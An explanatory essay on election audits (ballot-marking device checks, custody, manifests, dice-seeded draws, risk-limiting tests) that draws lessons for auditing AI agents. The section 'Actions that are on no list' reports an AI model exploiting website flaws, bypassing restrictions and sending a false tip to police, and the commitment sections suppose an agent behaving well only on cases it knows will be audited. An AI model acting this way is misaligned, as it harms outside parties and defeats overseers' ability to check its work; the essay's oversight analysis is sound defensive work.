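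Brad Raffensperger, Georgia's secretary of state, said that millions of voters checking their ballots was "proof" that the counted votes were the ones they intended. But the observers measured whether voters looked at their ballots. As far as anyone knows, none of those voters had an error to find, so the study can't show how many would have found one. A few seconds might be enough to check the vote for president, but not to check a long ballot. Voters can miss errors even in prominent races. Among the Ann Arbor participants who got no reminder, 37 had a wrong vote in one of the five best-known races, and only five of them identified it afterwards.

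### If one printout in a hundred is wrong

Suppose a million people vote on ballot-marking devices at 1,000 polling places, and hacked software switches 1 percent of the printouts, or 10,000 ballots, from Baker to Adams. If 6.6 percent of the affected voters report the error, as in Ann Arbor, 660 people get a fresh ballot. The other 9,340 wrong ballots go into the scanner. Each one takes a vote from Baker and gives it to Adams, so the margin moves by 18,680 votes, or almost 1.9 percentage points.

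The 660 complaints would be spread over 1,000 polling places, so about half would get none and most of the rest would get only one. If 86 percent of affected voters complained instead, there would be 8,600 complaints, and the margin would move by only 2,800 votes.

An attacker who knows the race is close can alter far fewer ballots. Bernhard and colleagues work out the smallest number of complaints that an outcome-changing attack would cause. Call the reported margin *m* and the share of affected voters who report and correct the error *d*. The attacker has to leave wrong votes on at least *m*/2 of all ballots. Because some voters will correct theirs, the attacker has to alter *m*/(2(1 − *d*)) to end up with that many. The share of all voters who complain is then:

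*a* = *md* / (2(1 − *d*))

With a margin of 0.5 percent, fewer than one voter in 5,000 would complain if the reporting rate were 6.6 percent, and about one in 67 would if it were 86 percent. Complaints rise faster than the reporting rate because the attacker must alter another ballot for each one that is corrected. If officials would act only when 1 percent of voters complained, more than 80 percent of affected voters would have to report the problem.

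Officials would also have to distinguish these complaints from those caused by voters' own mistakes. In Everett's vote-switching study, voters made at least one error of their own on 15 of the 59 ballots completed on the electronic machine. If one voter in 1,000 normally blames the device for their own mistake, officials in the example above would hear 1,000 complaints in a clean election and 1,660 in the hacked one. With good records from earlier elections, they would notice the increase, but 660 supporters of the losing candidate could produce the same increase by lying. Voters can also mistake a change made by the machine for their own error. Of the 44 people in Ann Arbor who wrote on the exit survey that their ballot had changed, five thought that they might have made the mistake themselves.

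A lack of complaints is therefore some evidence that the devices worked. Joe Biden won Georgia in 2020 by fewer than 12,000 votes. For misprinted ballots to have created that lead, about 6,000 would have had to go uncorrected, and at the Ann Arbor reporting rate more than 400 voters would have complained. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution found no reports of incorrectly printed ballots that year. That is odd, because some of the state's millions of voters must have touched the wrong name and asked for a new ballot. Poll workers may have dealt with complaints on the spot and told nobody. Jamroga and colleagues point out that voters' checks give the public evidence only if people know how many voters checked and how well, and can learn about the errors those voters find.

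### Why the voter can't prove it

Appel, DeMillo and Stark argue in *Ballot-Marking Devices (BMDs) Cannot Assure the Will of the Voters* (2020) that better checking would not solve the problem, because a voter who catches the device misprinting a vote has no evidence to show anyone. A typical device has cleared the screen by the time the printed ballot comes out. Keeping the choices on display would not help, since hacked software could change the screen to match the printout. Voters could film themselves, but that is illegal in most places because it would defeat the secret ballot.

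Even if officials believe the voter, they have no good way to respond. Appel and colleagues consider a rule that cancels an election if one voter in 400 reports a misprint, and reject it because a small group of liars could then cancel any election. A rule that starts an investigation is safer, but the investigation may be inconclusive. If experts examine the device and find no malicious code, that doesn't prove there was none. If they do find some, nobody can tell how many votes it changed, so the only remedy is to vote again.

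The argument is hard to answer when one voter complains, but weaker when many do. If 30 people at one polling place say a device printed Adams when they chose Baker, officials have good reason to test that device in front of witnesses, who could see it misprint again. Bernhard and colleagues recommend that officials record which device and contest each complaint concerns, collect the reports centrally during the election, and take a suspect device out of service. This could limit the damage, although malware might print correctly during the test, and nobody could recover the votes already cast.

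Better checking also helps even if nobody believes the voter, because a poll worker who thinks the voter made a mistake should still hand over a fresh ballot. In the example above, raising the reporting rate from 6.6 to 86 percent removes 85 percent of the stolen margin, even if no one proves that votes were altered.

### The case for the devices

Defenders of ballot marking devices first point to voters who can't easily mark paper by hand. These touchscreen computers can read the ballot aloud, enlarge the text or switch languages. Wallach (2019), in *On the security of ballot marking devices*, argues that officials can keep these benefits and still have security comparable to hand-marked paper if they audit the devices properly.

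Accessibility is a strong reason to have a device in every polling place, but a weaker reason to make everyone use one, as Georgia does for in-person voters. Bernhard and colleagues give the example of Maryland, where 1.8 percent of voters used the devices. To overturn a margin of 0.5 percent there, an attacker would have to leave wrong votes on about 14 percent of the device ballots, and about one device voter in 100 would complain, even at the low Ann Arbor rate. If the share of voters using the devices is less than half the margin, misprinting can't change the winner. Limiting device use protects the outcome better than it protects the voters who depend on the devices, since an attacker could single out people who use large text or an audio ballot, who are less likely to catch a misprint.

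Another argument for touchscreens is that people make mistakes with pens. David Becker, whose organisation had the contract for the Georgia study, told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that voters pick too many candidates or fill in the wrong oval, and that touchscreens prevent this. A touchscreen can block a second vote in the same race, but it can't detect that the voter meant to touch the name below. The low rate of ambiguous marks in Minnesota's 2008 recount doesn't show how often voters marked the wrong candidate, because a neatly filled wrong oval isn't ambiguous. Everett's data compare the two methods more directly: 4 of 15 hand-marked ballots contained an error, as did 15 of 59 on the electronic machine. Voters preferred the machine, but this tiny sample gives no sign that it made them more accurate.

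Appel and colleagues add that voters who mark a ballot with a pen have to catch their own mistakes, while those who use a device also have to catch the machine's. A hacker can make all the machine's mistakes favour one candidate, but voters' own mistakes will usually be more scattered unless the ballot is badly designed.

Kortum and colleagues point out that computers also prepare the blank forms for hand-marked ballots and could leave out a race or print the wrong party beside a name. The faulty form survives, though, so people can discover the error later. If software swaps the ovals for Adams and Baker in the scanner's layout, the scanner will count a vote for Baker as a vote for Adams, but a person reading the ballot will still see the mark next to Baker's name.

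Kortum and colleagues suggest that poll workers remind voters at the ballot box to check their ballots, or that officials set up a place for checking between the printer and the scanner. The experiments support speaking to voters at that point and encouraging them to bring a list of their choices. They don't support posting signs, as Georgia planned to do before the devices' first statewide election, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. A thorough check also takes time. If every voter with a 40-contest ballot spent four minutes reading it, polling places would need more room and might have longer queues.

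The best reply to Appel and colleagues is the live audit that Wallach proposes and Kortum and colleagues endorse. During voting hours, a team votes from a script on randomly chosen devices and then compares the printouts with the script. If they differ, the team can show that the device was wrong, which an ordinary voter can't do. If the software alters 1 percent of printouts at random across a state, 300 test ballots give a 95 percent chance of catching it.

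This works only if the software can't distinguish testers from voters. Someone who votes from a script may go unusually fast, so Kortum and colleagues suggest imitating the timing and choices of real voters. Testing is harder in small races. In a town with 3,000 voters and a margin of 1 percent, an attacker needs to switch about 15 votes, and the town would need about 600 test ballots for the same chance of catching the attack. Appel and colleagues consider the required number of tests prohibitive, which seems right for the town but not for the state. They also point out that a failed test in either place would show that there was a problem but not who won.

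### When a person approves an AI's decisions

A company whose AI agents settle refund requests might have a clerk approve each decision before the money is sent. Like a voter's glance at a printed ballot, this approval is useful only if the clerk reads the case and can tell a wrong decision from a right one. The ballot experiments suggest how to measure the share of wrong decisions a clerk catches, and why asking clerks how careful they are is a poor substitute. The rates measured in those experiments can't be used for refund work.

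The company has two advantages over an election office. It can test whether the clerk notices errors by putting wrong decisions into the clerk's normal queue, as long as it pulls them out before they affect a customer. Officials can't run this test on real voters by giving them false ballots. Also, unlike a vote, the clerk's work isn't secret, so a clerk who finds an error can prove it with the customer's original message, if the company kept it.

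Suppose the company plants 100 wrong decisions over a month and the clerk catches 40. The software that displays the cases also records which messages the clerk opened. If the clerk never opened the customer's message in 45 of the 60 missed cases, most of the misses came from not looking, perhaps because the clerk has too many cases or too little reason to care. The clerk caught 73 percent of the 55 cases that were opened. The 15 misses among them call for a different remedy, such as training, a clearer policy or a more knowledgeable reviewer. A company that knew only the overall catch rate might spend its money on the wrong remedy.

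The planted errors have to resemble the agent's real ones. If a manager changes only the word "refund" to "refuse", the explanation underneath will no longer fit and the clerk will easily spot the error. Real errors may come with a persuasive explanation, since training on human ratings can make wrong answers more convincing. Konrad and colleagues also cite a finding that reasoning models' explanations often don't mention a hint the models used, so even a sincere-sounding explanation may leave out what drove the decision. Planting errors that the agent made in the past, with the explanations it gave at the time, would be better. The results would still be somewhat uncertain, because managers can't plant types of error that haven't been discovered.

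A clerk who reads only the agent's explanation is not checking the record. One participant in Ann Arbor had a printout that was wrong, although the screen had been correct. When a poll worker asked about the printout, the participant answered, "I checked it on the screen, it better be right."

In the experiments with lists, voters did best when they could compare the printout with something the machine had not produced. A clerk or a second AI reviewer could get the same benefit by deciding the case before seeing the agent's answer. This takes a clerk about as long as handling the case without AI, so the company would probably do it only for a random sample. Judging by the sign in Ann Arbor, a permanent notice that AI can make mistakes would probably do little for the other cases.

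Approving AI decisions may also be duller than checking a ballot. Every participant in Ann Arbor had an error to find, and most missed it. A clerk whose agent is right 99 times in 100 will usually find none, which makes it easy to stop looking.

### Work that is hard to judge

Some work is hard to judge even when people check it carefully. Suppose an AI system ranks research proposals, and a company asks two experienced scientists to check its choices. They read 100 pairs of proposals in full and prefer different proposals in 25 of the pairs. More careful reading may not settle those cases, because the scientists disagree about which ideas are promising.

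Officials in Minnesota could interpret almost every ballot, so an audit can treat a person's reading of a ballot as correct with little loss of accuracy. If an audit treated one scientist's view of a proposal as correct, the scientist's own errors could obscure the ones the audit was meant to find.

Ballots are easy to read because voters choose from a short list, the rules define what counts as a mark, and a reader needs no other knowledge. Some AI outputs are nearly as easy to check when the reviewer has an independent record. An ordinary person can tell whether a payment went to the account number on the claimant's form, whether a customer complained within 30 days, or whether a quotation appears in the document the AI cited. Two people checking separately should almost always agree.

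Other outputs need an expert to check them. It usually takes a doctor to tell whether an AI's summary of a patient's file left out something important, and flawed computer code may look fine to anyone but a specialist. Agreement between two reviewers is a useful test here, but it isn't enough, because the same plausible explanation can mislead both.

Konrad and colleagues distinguish formal, empirical and institutional ways of checking outputs, and the first two can sometimes replace a difficult judgment with an easier one. A proof-checking program can check a mathematical proof, so nobody has to follow the argument, although someone still has to read the theorem to confirm that it is the one they wanted. People can check a prediction by waiting. Few people could judge an AI's reasons for predicting that a pump will fail within a month, but anyone at the plant can see whether it failed.

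Hiring decisions and research plans are harder to check, because people may disagree about what a good one is even years later. Many office decisions fall in between. In the refund example, the dates are as easy to read as a ballot, but clerks may disagree about what counts as "reasonable evidence of damage." The company could change the rule to require a photograph that shows a crack or a tear. Clerks would then agree more often, and an audit of their readings would be more informative. But some customers whose goods arrived broken would lose their refunds because the damage didn't show in a photograph.

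## Custody, complete lists and the random draw

An audit can confirm the wrong winner even when people read the ballots correctly, because someone may have swapped ballots, left a box off the list the auditors drew from, or found out in advance which ballots they would pull. Election officials guard against these failures by sealing the ballot boxes, keeping a complete list of them, and rolling dice to make the draw unpredictable.

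### From the ballot box to the storeroom

People stole elections with paper ballots long before voting machines existed. Freedom to Tinker's *Cheating with paper ballots* describes Duval County, Texas, in 1948, where a party boss told election judges what share of the vote to report, whatever the ballots showed. It also describes how someone working on a recount can hide a bit of pencil lead under a fingernail and add a second mark to ballots for the candidate they don't like, which makes those votes invalid.

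After the polls close, poll workers put the voted ballots in a container, fasten it with a numbered seal, and sign a log whenever the container changes hands. The seal is useful only if someone later compares its number with the log. *When Audits and Recounts Distract from Election Integrity* (Stark, 2024) recommends that officials routinely check the seals, custody logs and surveillance video. Observers from both parties also help, although in Duval County intimidation kept the opposition away.

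Ballots are exposed to less tampering when they travel less before the first count. In many countries poll workers open the box as soon as voting ends and count the ballots in front of witnesses, which works well because each ballot has only one contest. American ballots often have many, so the next best option is to have a scanner at the polling place count each ballot as the voter casts it. Anyone who later swaps the paper also has to change the scanner's count, or the mismatch will show that something is wrong. Ballots that travel to a central office before their first scan don't have this protection.

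Officials also have to account for every sheet of paper. Suppose a polling place receives 1,000 blank ballots and returns 700 voted, 20 spoiled and 280 unused. These add up to 1,000, and the check-in book should show 700 voters. If the box holds 712 ballots instead, somebody may have added 12, or poll workers may have forgotten to check in 12 voters. If it holds 690, officials need to find out what happened to the other 10. Stark wants people to do this accounting by hand, without relying on the voting system's reports, and then to compare the number of ballots with the number of electronic records.

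The compliance audit reviews all this evidence before anyone relies on a sample. Bañuelos and Stark (2012), in *Limiting Risk by Turning Manifest Phantoms into Evil Zombies*, call a risk-limiting audit "mere theater" if there is no strong evidence that the paper record is accurate.

### Why the list can't come from the scanners

To draw ballots at random, auditors number them using the ballot manifest, which lists how many ballots are in each box. If the first box has 240 ballots, ballot 241 is the first one in the second box. In an example from Bañuelos and Stark, the random number 17,256 leads to the 142nd ballot in the 89th box.

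Officials could easily print such a list from the voting system, which records how many ballots it scanned in each batch. But if workers forgot to scan a box, that box won't be on the list, and the auditors will never draw a ballot from it. Stark objects that an audit based on the system's own list is "trusting the voting system to check itself".

A list that includes every box can still mislead an audit if it gives the wrong number of ballots for each. Fuller, Harrison and Russell (2026), in *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests*, imagine 100 ballots in two stacks, one with 49 ballots, all for Adams, and the other with 51, all for Baker, so Baker won. If the list swaps these sizes, auditors who choose a stack with probability proportional to its listed size, and then take any ballot from it, will draw an Adams ballot 51 percent of the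 time. The sample will tend to support the wrong winner even though nobody has altered a ballot.

Real stacks are rarely so one-sided, but cities and rural areas often vote very differently, so the same distortion can occur on a smaller scale. Fuller and colleagues warn that errors in the listed stack sizes can invalidate an audit's guarantee if they are about as large as the margin.

### Ballots that nobody can find

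Honest officials make mistakes in these lists too. Bañuelos and Stark have seen workers file a few of one precinct's ballots with another's, which makes the list wrong for both precincts. Their remedy is for auditors to assume the worst about any listed ballot they draw but can't find. In an audit that looks only at the sampled ballots, the missing ballot counts as a vote for every losing candidate. In an audit that compares ballots with the scanner's records, it counts as a vote for a loser that the scanner recorded as a vote for the winner.

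The two stacks show why this works. The list gives the first stack 51 positions, but it has only 49 ballots, so positions 50 and 51 lead to nothing. The auditors count both as votes for Baker, because Adams was the reported winner. The second stack has 49 listed positions, and all lead to Baker ballots. The two empty positions make up for the two Baker ballots that the list left out, so the 100 positions give 49 votes for Adams and 51 for Baker, which is the true result.

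Bañuelos and Stark prove that the substitution never makes an audit more likely to confirm a wrong winner than it would be with an accurate list. But auditors have to look for the exact position they drew. If they cut the stack like a pack of cards and take whatever ballot they find, they won't notice that ballot number 50 doesn't exist.

The method also works if the whole list is too short, provided officials know the maximum possible number of ballots. Suppose they list 22,371 ballots and are sure that voters cast no more than 24,000. The auditors draw numbers from 1 to 24,000 and treat any number above 22,371 as a worst-case ballot. About 7 percent of draws will be above 22,371, which makes the audit longer and may lead to a full hand count. If the 1,629 possible extra ballots could change the winner, Bañuelos and Stark advise investigating instead. They give the same advice when the list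 has more ballots than there were voters, because that suggests ballot-box stuffing or another serious problem.

*MERGE* (2024), a proposal for letting people vote in person at remote locations, applies this rule to paper ballots that arrive late or get lost in the mail. The rule stops missing ballots from helping the reported winner, but a full hand count still can't include ballots that no longer exist, such as those in a box that somebody burned.

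### Weighing ballots instead of counting them

Making a reliable list takes a lot of work because people normally have to handle every ballot. Fuller and colleagues estimate that this takes about three seconds per ballot, or nearly 14,000 hours for the 16 million ballots that Californians cast in 2024. With a margin of 3 percent, auditors might then need to read only 263 of those ballots. The scanners' list requires no extra work and is usually right, so it is tempting to use it instead.

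Fuller and colleagues propose testing the scanners' list before using it. People first estimate the size of each batch without the voting system, for example by weighing the ballots or measuring the height of the stack. In the simulated version, each estimate has to be within about 5 percent of the true size. If the scanner's figure for any batch differs from the estimate by more than about 5 percent, the audit can't continue with that list. After this check, the listed size of any batch can be wrong by at most about 10 percent.

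That is still too rough for a close race, so auditors also draw some batches at random, with larger batches more likely to be chosen, and count the ballots in them exactly. If a share *p* of the ballots is in badly listed batches, the chance that *k* draws miss all of those batches is (1 − *p*)^*k*. For example, if a tenth of the ballots were in such batches, 29 draws would miss all of them less than 5 percent of the time.

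The audit has to allow for that chance. An audit with a 5 percent risk limit might allot one percentage point to the chance that the list is bad and four to the chance that the sample is misleading. Auditors also have to test against a smaller margin, because small errors may remain in the list. Both changes require them to read more ballots.

In California, at a 3 percent margin, people would count about 21,000 ballots to test the list, and the sample they read would grow from 263 ballots to 836. The whole audit would take about 32 hours. In Connecticut, at a 1 percent margin, they would count about 73,000 of 1.7 million ballots, and the sample would grow from 1,020 ballots to 3,496.

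These times come from a model, and a real audit could go less smoothly. One inaccurate batch in the sample stops the procedure, and a batch of 100 ballots has to match exactly. For audits that use only the votes on sampled ballots, Fuller and colleagues find that close races with fewer than a million ballots still need a full count. Even so, under the proposal, testing the scanners' list may take days instead of months, so the time required is no longer a good excuse for trusting the list untested.

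### Georgia's hand count in 2020

Joe Biden beat Donald Trump in Georgia by fewer than 12,000 votes in 2020. The state then hired the organisation VotingWorks to run what it called a risk-limiting audit, in which people counted all the paper ballots by hand. A machine recount followed. Brad Raffensperger, the secretary of state, said the audit proved that the machines had counted accurately and that "no votes were flipped". The official report found "sufficient evidence that the correct winner was reported".

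Stark examined the published files, along with electronic records from a lawsuit, and concluded that none of the three counts could show who won. He focused on Fulton County, which includes most of Atlanta, but saw no reason to think the problems were limited to that county.

In the hand count, teams sorted each batch by candidate, counted the stacks and wrote the totals on a paper sheet. Other workers typed these totals into a database. The secretary of state's website had images of 1,927 sheets from Fulton County, but the audit spreadsheet had only 1,916 rows for them. Stark identified 11 sheets missing from the spreadsheet, with 2,288 votes for Biden, 1,582 for Trump and 65 for the Libertarian, Jo Jorgensen. Including them would widen the gap between the hand count and the first machine count in Fulton from 634 votes to 4,569, or 0.87 percent. Raffensperger had put the highest error rate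 in any county at 0.73 percent. Brian Kemp, the governor, called the audit report "sloppy, inconsistent" and also complained of duplicated entries.

The machine counts also had problems. Fulton's first count produced 528,776 ballot records and its recount produced 527,925, and the county did not explain the difference. Images were missing for hundreds of thousands of ballots in the first count and nearly 18,000 in the recount. Two recount batches began with the same 214 printouts in the same order, including write-in votes for Willie Nelson and Alexander Hamilton, because workers had scanned them twice within about five minutes.

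The people suing the state identified 2,871 ballots that they said the recount included two or three times. Stark checked a random 100 of the hand-marked ones and agreed about 98. He also found at least 12 hand-marked ballots from a single precinct that the first machine count had included twice. The three counts of that precinct's Election Day votes did not agree either:

| Count | Trump | Biden | Jorgensen |
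|---|---|---|---|
| First machine count | 193 | 88 | 11 |
| Hand count | 243 | 88 | 11 |
| Machine recount | 162 | 73 | 9 |

Raffensperger attributed the differences between the hand count and the first machine count to human error, citing a study that found error rates of up to 2 percent in hand counts. An error rate of that size can't explain 50 extra votes for Trump in a precinct where the machines had counted 193. Workers may have mixed up Election Day ballots with early ones, but Stark doubts that this would affect one candidate so much more than the others.

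The underlying problem was that Georgia had no independent inventory of ballots. During the hand count, counties discovered thousands of ballots missing from the first count, some because workers had not uploaded all the memory cards. The audit helped counties catch their mistakes, as the secretary of state's office said, but without a record of how many ballots there should be, nobody could tell whether the counties had found them all.

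Stark argues that an audit can "tie a bow around" a well-run election but can't repair a badly run one. He thinks auditing an untrustworthy record does harm because it distracts from the record's flaws. Raffensperger cited the audit and the recount in court while defending the state against voters who wanted the option of marking their ballots by hand. He was using the audit to argue against improving the record, even though it could not detect misprinted, missing or extra ballots.

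This criticism is not evidence that Trump won. Stark found no evidence of widespread fraud, and the 11 missing sheets would have added 706 votes to Biden's lead. The 2,871 repeated ballots account for about 3,200 extra scans in the recount. Even if all of those scans were for Biden, they would be less than a third of his statewide lead. These are only the errors that Stark and the plaintiffs could find in one county, so the true number of errors could be higher.

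In a later version of the paper, Stark writes that there is no evidence that the outcome was wrong and none that it was correct. The second claim seems too strong. People and machines counted the ballots separately and both found that Biden had won, which makes it less likely that a scanner fault changed the winner. But all the counts relied on the same poorly tracked ballots, so their agreement is weak evidence that the set of ballots was complete.

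### Rolling the dice last

Once officials have a trustworthy list, they still need to choose ballots in a way that nobody can predict or influence. They do it in this order:

1. They publish the results that the audit will test, along with the manifest. If the auditors are going to compare ballots with the scanner's records, officials have to fix those records now as well.
2. People roll ten-sided dice in public, and the digits together form a number called the seed.
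3. A published program turns the seed into a series of random-looking numbers. It typically attaches 1, 2, 3 and so on to the seed, scrambles each combination with a standard formula, and scales the results to the number of ballots.
4. The manifest shows which box and position each number leads to.

The program that selects the ballots always produces the same numbers from the same seed, so anyone can run their own version and check that the auditors pulled the right ballots. Freedom to Tinker describes a 2018 audit in Orange County, California, where anyone could also check the totals, because the teams used paper forms to record what they saw on the ballots before a computer added up the results.

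The dice have to be rolled after the scanner's records are final, or a cheat could hide false records from the audit. In a town with 10,000 ballots, for example, Baker beats Adams by 5,200 to 4,800. A cheat who controls the records switches 400 of them from Baker to Adams, so the town reports that Adams won by 5,200 to 4,800. The auditors compare 200 random ballots with their records. If the cheat can't predict which ballots they will draw, the chance that they miss all 400 switched records is less than 1 in 3,000. If the cheat learns the seed before the records are final, they can work out which 200 ballots will be drawn and switch 400 of the other 9,800 records. Every ballot the auditors check will then match its record, and they will confirm that Adams won.

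Someone who has a key to the storeroom and learns the seed early could replace only the ballots that the auditors are about to draw. The ballots therefore have to stay sealed after the dice roll until people fetch them in front of observers.

Officials who could choose the seed could switch records first, then have a computer try a few thousand seeds and announce one that missed all the switched records. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016), which is about automated decisions by governments and companies, describes a version of this trick as "shopping" for random values. It adds that someone can also shop by changing the order of the cases after learning the random numbers. In an election, officials prevent this by fixing the order of the boxes on the manifest before anyone rolls the dice.

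Dice can be weighted, and other random draws can also be biased or rigged. Kroll and colleagues cite the 1969 draft lottery, a physical draw of birthdays that favoured some months. They also describe a lottery employee who installed software on the computer that made the draw and used it to buy winning tickets. One remedy is to let people who distrust each other contribute to the seed. If each candidate's representative rolls some of the dice, the seed is unpredictable as long as at least one of them rolls fairly.

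### A list of the agent's cases that the agent didn't write

Nobody seems to have tried this whole procedure on an AI-run process, but the refund company could copy most of it. The company first needs a complete list of requests, compiled without the agent. Its website could number each request on arrival and save the record where the agent can't change it. If the agent manages the inbox and assigns the numbers, it could lose a request before any other system records it.

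Suppose the website lists 10,000 requests for the month and the agent's log has 9,600 decisions, of which 97 percent followed the policy. An auditor who samples from the log will probably confirm the 97 percent, because it is true of the cases in the log. But only 9,312 of the 10,000 requests are known to have been decided correctly. The worst-case rule counts the 400 requests missing from the log as wrong, so that the company can't benefit from losing records. That puts compliance at 93 percent, below the company's standard of 95 percent. The agent may have handled those 400 correctly, and the company can avoid the penalty by finding the records.

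The company should also check the bank's records for refunds to people who never asked for one, since a list of requests would not reveal those payments. This is like checking whether a ballot box holds more ballots than there were voters. A company that pays another firm for each use of the AI model can also match the uses on the bill with cases, tests and abandoned attempts, which is similar to counting blank ballots. If the bill shows 12,000 uses and the company can explain only 11,000, it should find out what the agent was doing in the other 1,000.

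### Fixing the answers before the draw

Unlike an election office, which can publish its results before the draw, a company can't publish its customers' complaints. It can instead use what Kroll and colleagues call a cryptographic commitment. A program turns a file into a short code and a separate key. The code reveals nothing about the file, so the company can publish the code before the draw. When the company later hands over the file and the key, anyone can check that they match the code, and finding a different file that matches is practically impossible.

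The company would make a separate commitment for each of the 10,000 requests and publish all the codes. People outside the company would then roll the dice, and the company would open only the cases the dice selected, so the other customers' details would stay private. The auditors would check each opened file against its code before comparing it with the customer's original messages.

Each commitment should cover the reporting AI's judgment of the case as well as the agent's decision. The customer has already received the decision, so it is hard to change without anyone noticing. But the reporting AI's judgment, for example that a refusal followed the policy, may exist only in the company's files. If that AI learned which cases the auditors would read, it could correct its judgments on those and leave the rest wrong. This would have the same effect as switching only the records that the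 auditors won't draw.

The agent must not know in advance which cases will be audited, or it could be careful only with those. Rolling the dice after the end of the month solves this for refunds. For decisions that people need to check before they take effect, the company can commit to each decision and then draw at random whether someone reviews it. The draw should not depend on a random-number program that the agent can read or modify.

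A commitment shows that a file hasn't changed since the company sealed it, but not that the file was true or that the company sealed every file. The company could publish a meaningless code and then say it had lost the key. Kroll and colleagues suggest that an overseer could punish this and assume the worst about the missing file. They compare this approach to a federal court rule that lets a judge presume that lost electronic evidence was unfavourable to a party that deliberately failed to preserve it. Bañuelos and Stark's rule for lost ballots is nearly the same, but it applies even if the loss was innocent.

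Kroll and colleagues prefer to avoid such disputes with zero-knowledge proofs, which mathematically prove a statement about secret information without revealing that information. A company could use one to prove that its committed decision rule, applied to the committed facts of a case, gives the committed decision. This would show that it used the same rule for everyone. The rule could still be wrong, so the auditors would still have to read cases.

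### Actions that are on no list

In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on other organisations' websites, including some belonging to federal, state and local government agencies. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) describes how Claude used basic software flaws to run commands, submitted forms it should not have, and bypassed restrictions to get at public data. Anthropic considered these incidents less severe than some earlier ones.

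One of the forms went to the Philadelphia police. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carrying them out. On July 18 it sent a tip about an unsolved murder that included the false statement "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area". CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police about the tip on October 7, more than two months later.

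Suppose an auditor had randomly sampled a list of the tasks that Anthropic's staff had given the model. The list would have included an instruction to try out tasks on a webpage, but not the tip to the police, because the model invented that task itself. Even a very large sample would therefore have missed the tip. The police had a record of it from the day it arrived, but no reason to know that an AI model had sent it.

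A better list would come from a separate system that all the model's internet traffic must pass through and that records every request. Even then, random sampling would be the wrong way to look for the tip. If the model made a million requests, a sample of 1,000 would have one chance in 1,000 of including the tip. Sampling works well for measuring common errors, such as refunds that break the policy 5 percent of the time. To find a single harmful action, the company would do better to search the complete record for every form the model submitted to an outside website.

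The complete record might still have gaps. A model that can run commands on somebody else's computer could act from there, where the company's system wouldn't record it. Missing ballots are easier to deal with because officials know roughly how many people voted. Bañuelos and Stark's method depends on such an upper limit, and they doubt any method could work without one. The refund company has an upper limit on its requests, but nobody has one for everything an agent might do on the internet. The company can set a limit only by restricting what the agent can reach. Anthropic did something like this after the incidents by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

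## The statistical test that limits the risk

Once officials have sealed and listed the ballots and rolled the dice, people start pulling ballots and reading them, and they need a rule for when to stop. The rule should usually let them stop early if the reported winner won, and very rarely let them stop if the reported winner lost, even though nobody knows which is true.

### Starting from the assumption that the winner lost

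Suppose a town reports that Adams beat Baker by 55 percent to 45. The auditors start by assuming that Adams actually tied or lost. Statisticians call this assumption the null hypothesis. If the sampled ballots make it implausible enough, the auditors reject it and the reported result stands. If not, they examine more ballots.

The audit starts by assuming that Adams lost, even though this may seem unfair to election officials, whose results are usually right. A small sample can then cause extra work but can't help a wrong winner. Suppose an auditor reads no ballots at all. If the auditor trusts the result and looks for evidence against it, there will be none, so the result passes. If the auditor assumes that Adams lost, there will be no evidence against that either, so the town has to count every ballot. *RiLACS* (2021), a paper on audit methods, describes rejecting the hypothesis that the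 reported winner lost as "affirmative evidence" for the reported result.

Karov and Naor (2023), in *New Algorithms and Applications for Risk-Limiting Audits*, write the guarantee as a formula. If α is the risk limit, the following has to hold for every possible set of ballots:

If the winner on paper differs from the reported winner, Pr(the audit approves the result) ≤ α.

The risk limit applies to every possible set of ballots, including the worst case. It holds even if a cheat knows the audit method and falsifies the count in whatever way is hardest to catch, as long as the cheat can't predict which ballots will be drawn. Auditors may use the machine's totals to save work, but the guarantee has to hold even if those totals are false.

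Many older audits instead check a fixed share of the ballots. *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (Lindeman and Stark, 2012) gives the example of California, where each county counted 1 percent of its precincts by hand whatever the margin. In a county with 1,000 precincts of 500 voters each, faulty software might switch 100 votes from Baker to Adams in each of 20 precincts. That would move the margin by 4,000 votes, or 0.8 percentage points, which could change the winner of a close race. A hand count of ten random precincts would miss all 20 faulty ones about 82 percent of the time. But in a landslide, those ten precincts would contain far more ballots than auditors need to read.

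Requiring a larger share doesn't solve this. Shacham, in *Single-Ballot Risk-Limiting Audits Using Convex Optimization*, considers a hand count of 20 percent of the ballots unrealistic when the margin is wide. Counting whole precincts is also inefficient, because neighbours often vote alike. Lindeman and Stark note that auditors can learn almost as much from 100 ballots drawn from the whole contest as from 100 entire precincts.

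### A test that needs only a calculator

*BRAVO* (Lindeman, Stark and Yates, 2012) proposes a test that adjusts the number of ballots read to the margin. BRAVO is a ballot-polling audit, so it uses only the votes on the sampled ballots. For the town's 55 to 45 result and a 5 percent risk limit, the auditors start with a value of 1. They multiply it by 1.1 for each vote they draw for Adams and by 0.9 for each vote for Baker. A ballot with no valid vote leaves the value unchanged. They stop and accept the result when the value reaches 20.

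| Ballot drawn | Vote | Running value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adams | 1.100 |
| 2 | Adams | 1.210 |
| 3 | Baker | 1.089 |
| 4 | Adams | 1.198 |
| 5 | Baker | 1.078 |

Each multiplier is the probability of drawing a vote for that candidate if the reported result is right, divided by the probability in a tie. For Adams, this is 0.55/0.50 = 1.1, and for Baker, it is 0.45/0.50 = 0.9. The running value is how many times more likely the sample is under the reported shares than under a tie. The stopping point is 1 divided by the risk limit, or 1/0.05 = 20.

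The order of the votes doesn't affect the product, so anyone can check the value from the tally. If the first 100 valid votes are 60 for Adams and 40 for Baker, it is:

1.1⁶⁰ × 0.9⁴⁰ ≈ 304.5 × 0.0148 ≈ 4.5

That is well short of 20, although a lead of 60 to 40 looks convincing. If the contest were tied, fewer than 3 percent of samples of 100 ballots would show 60 or more votes for Adams, so a conventional test at the 5 percent level would accept the result. But that test assumes that the auditors planned to look only once, after 100 ballots. BRAVO lets them look after every ballot, which gives them many more chances to be misled by a lucky streak, so it requires stronger evidence.

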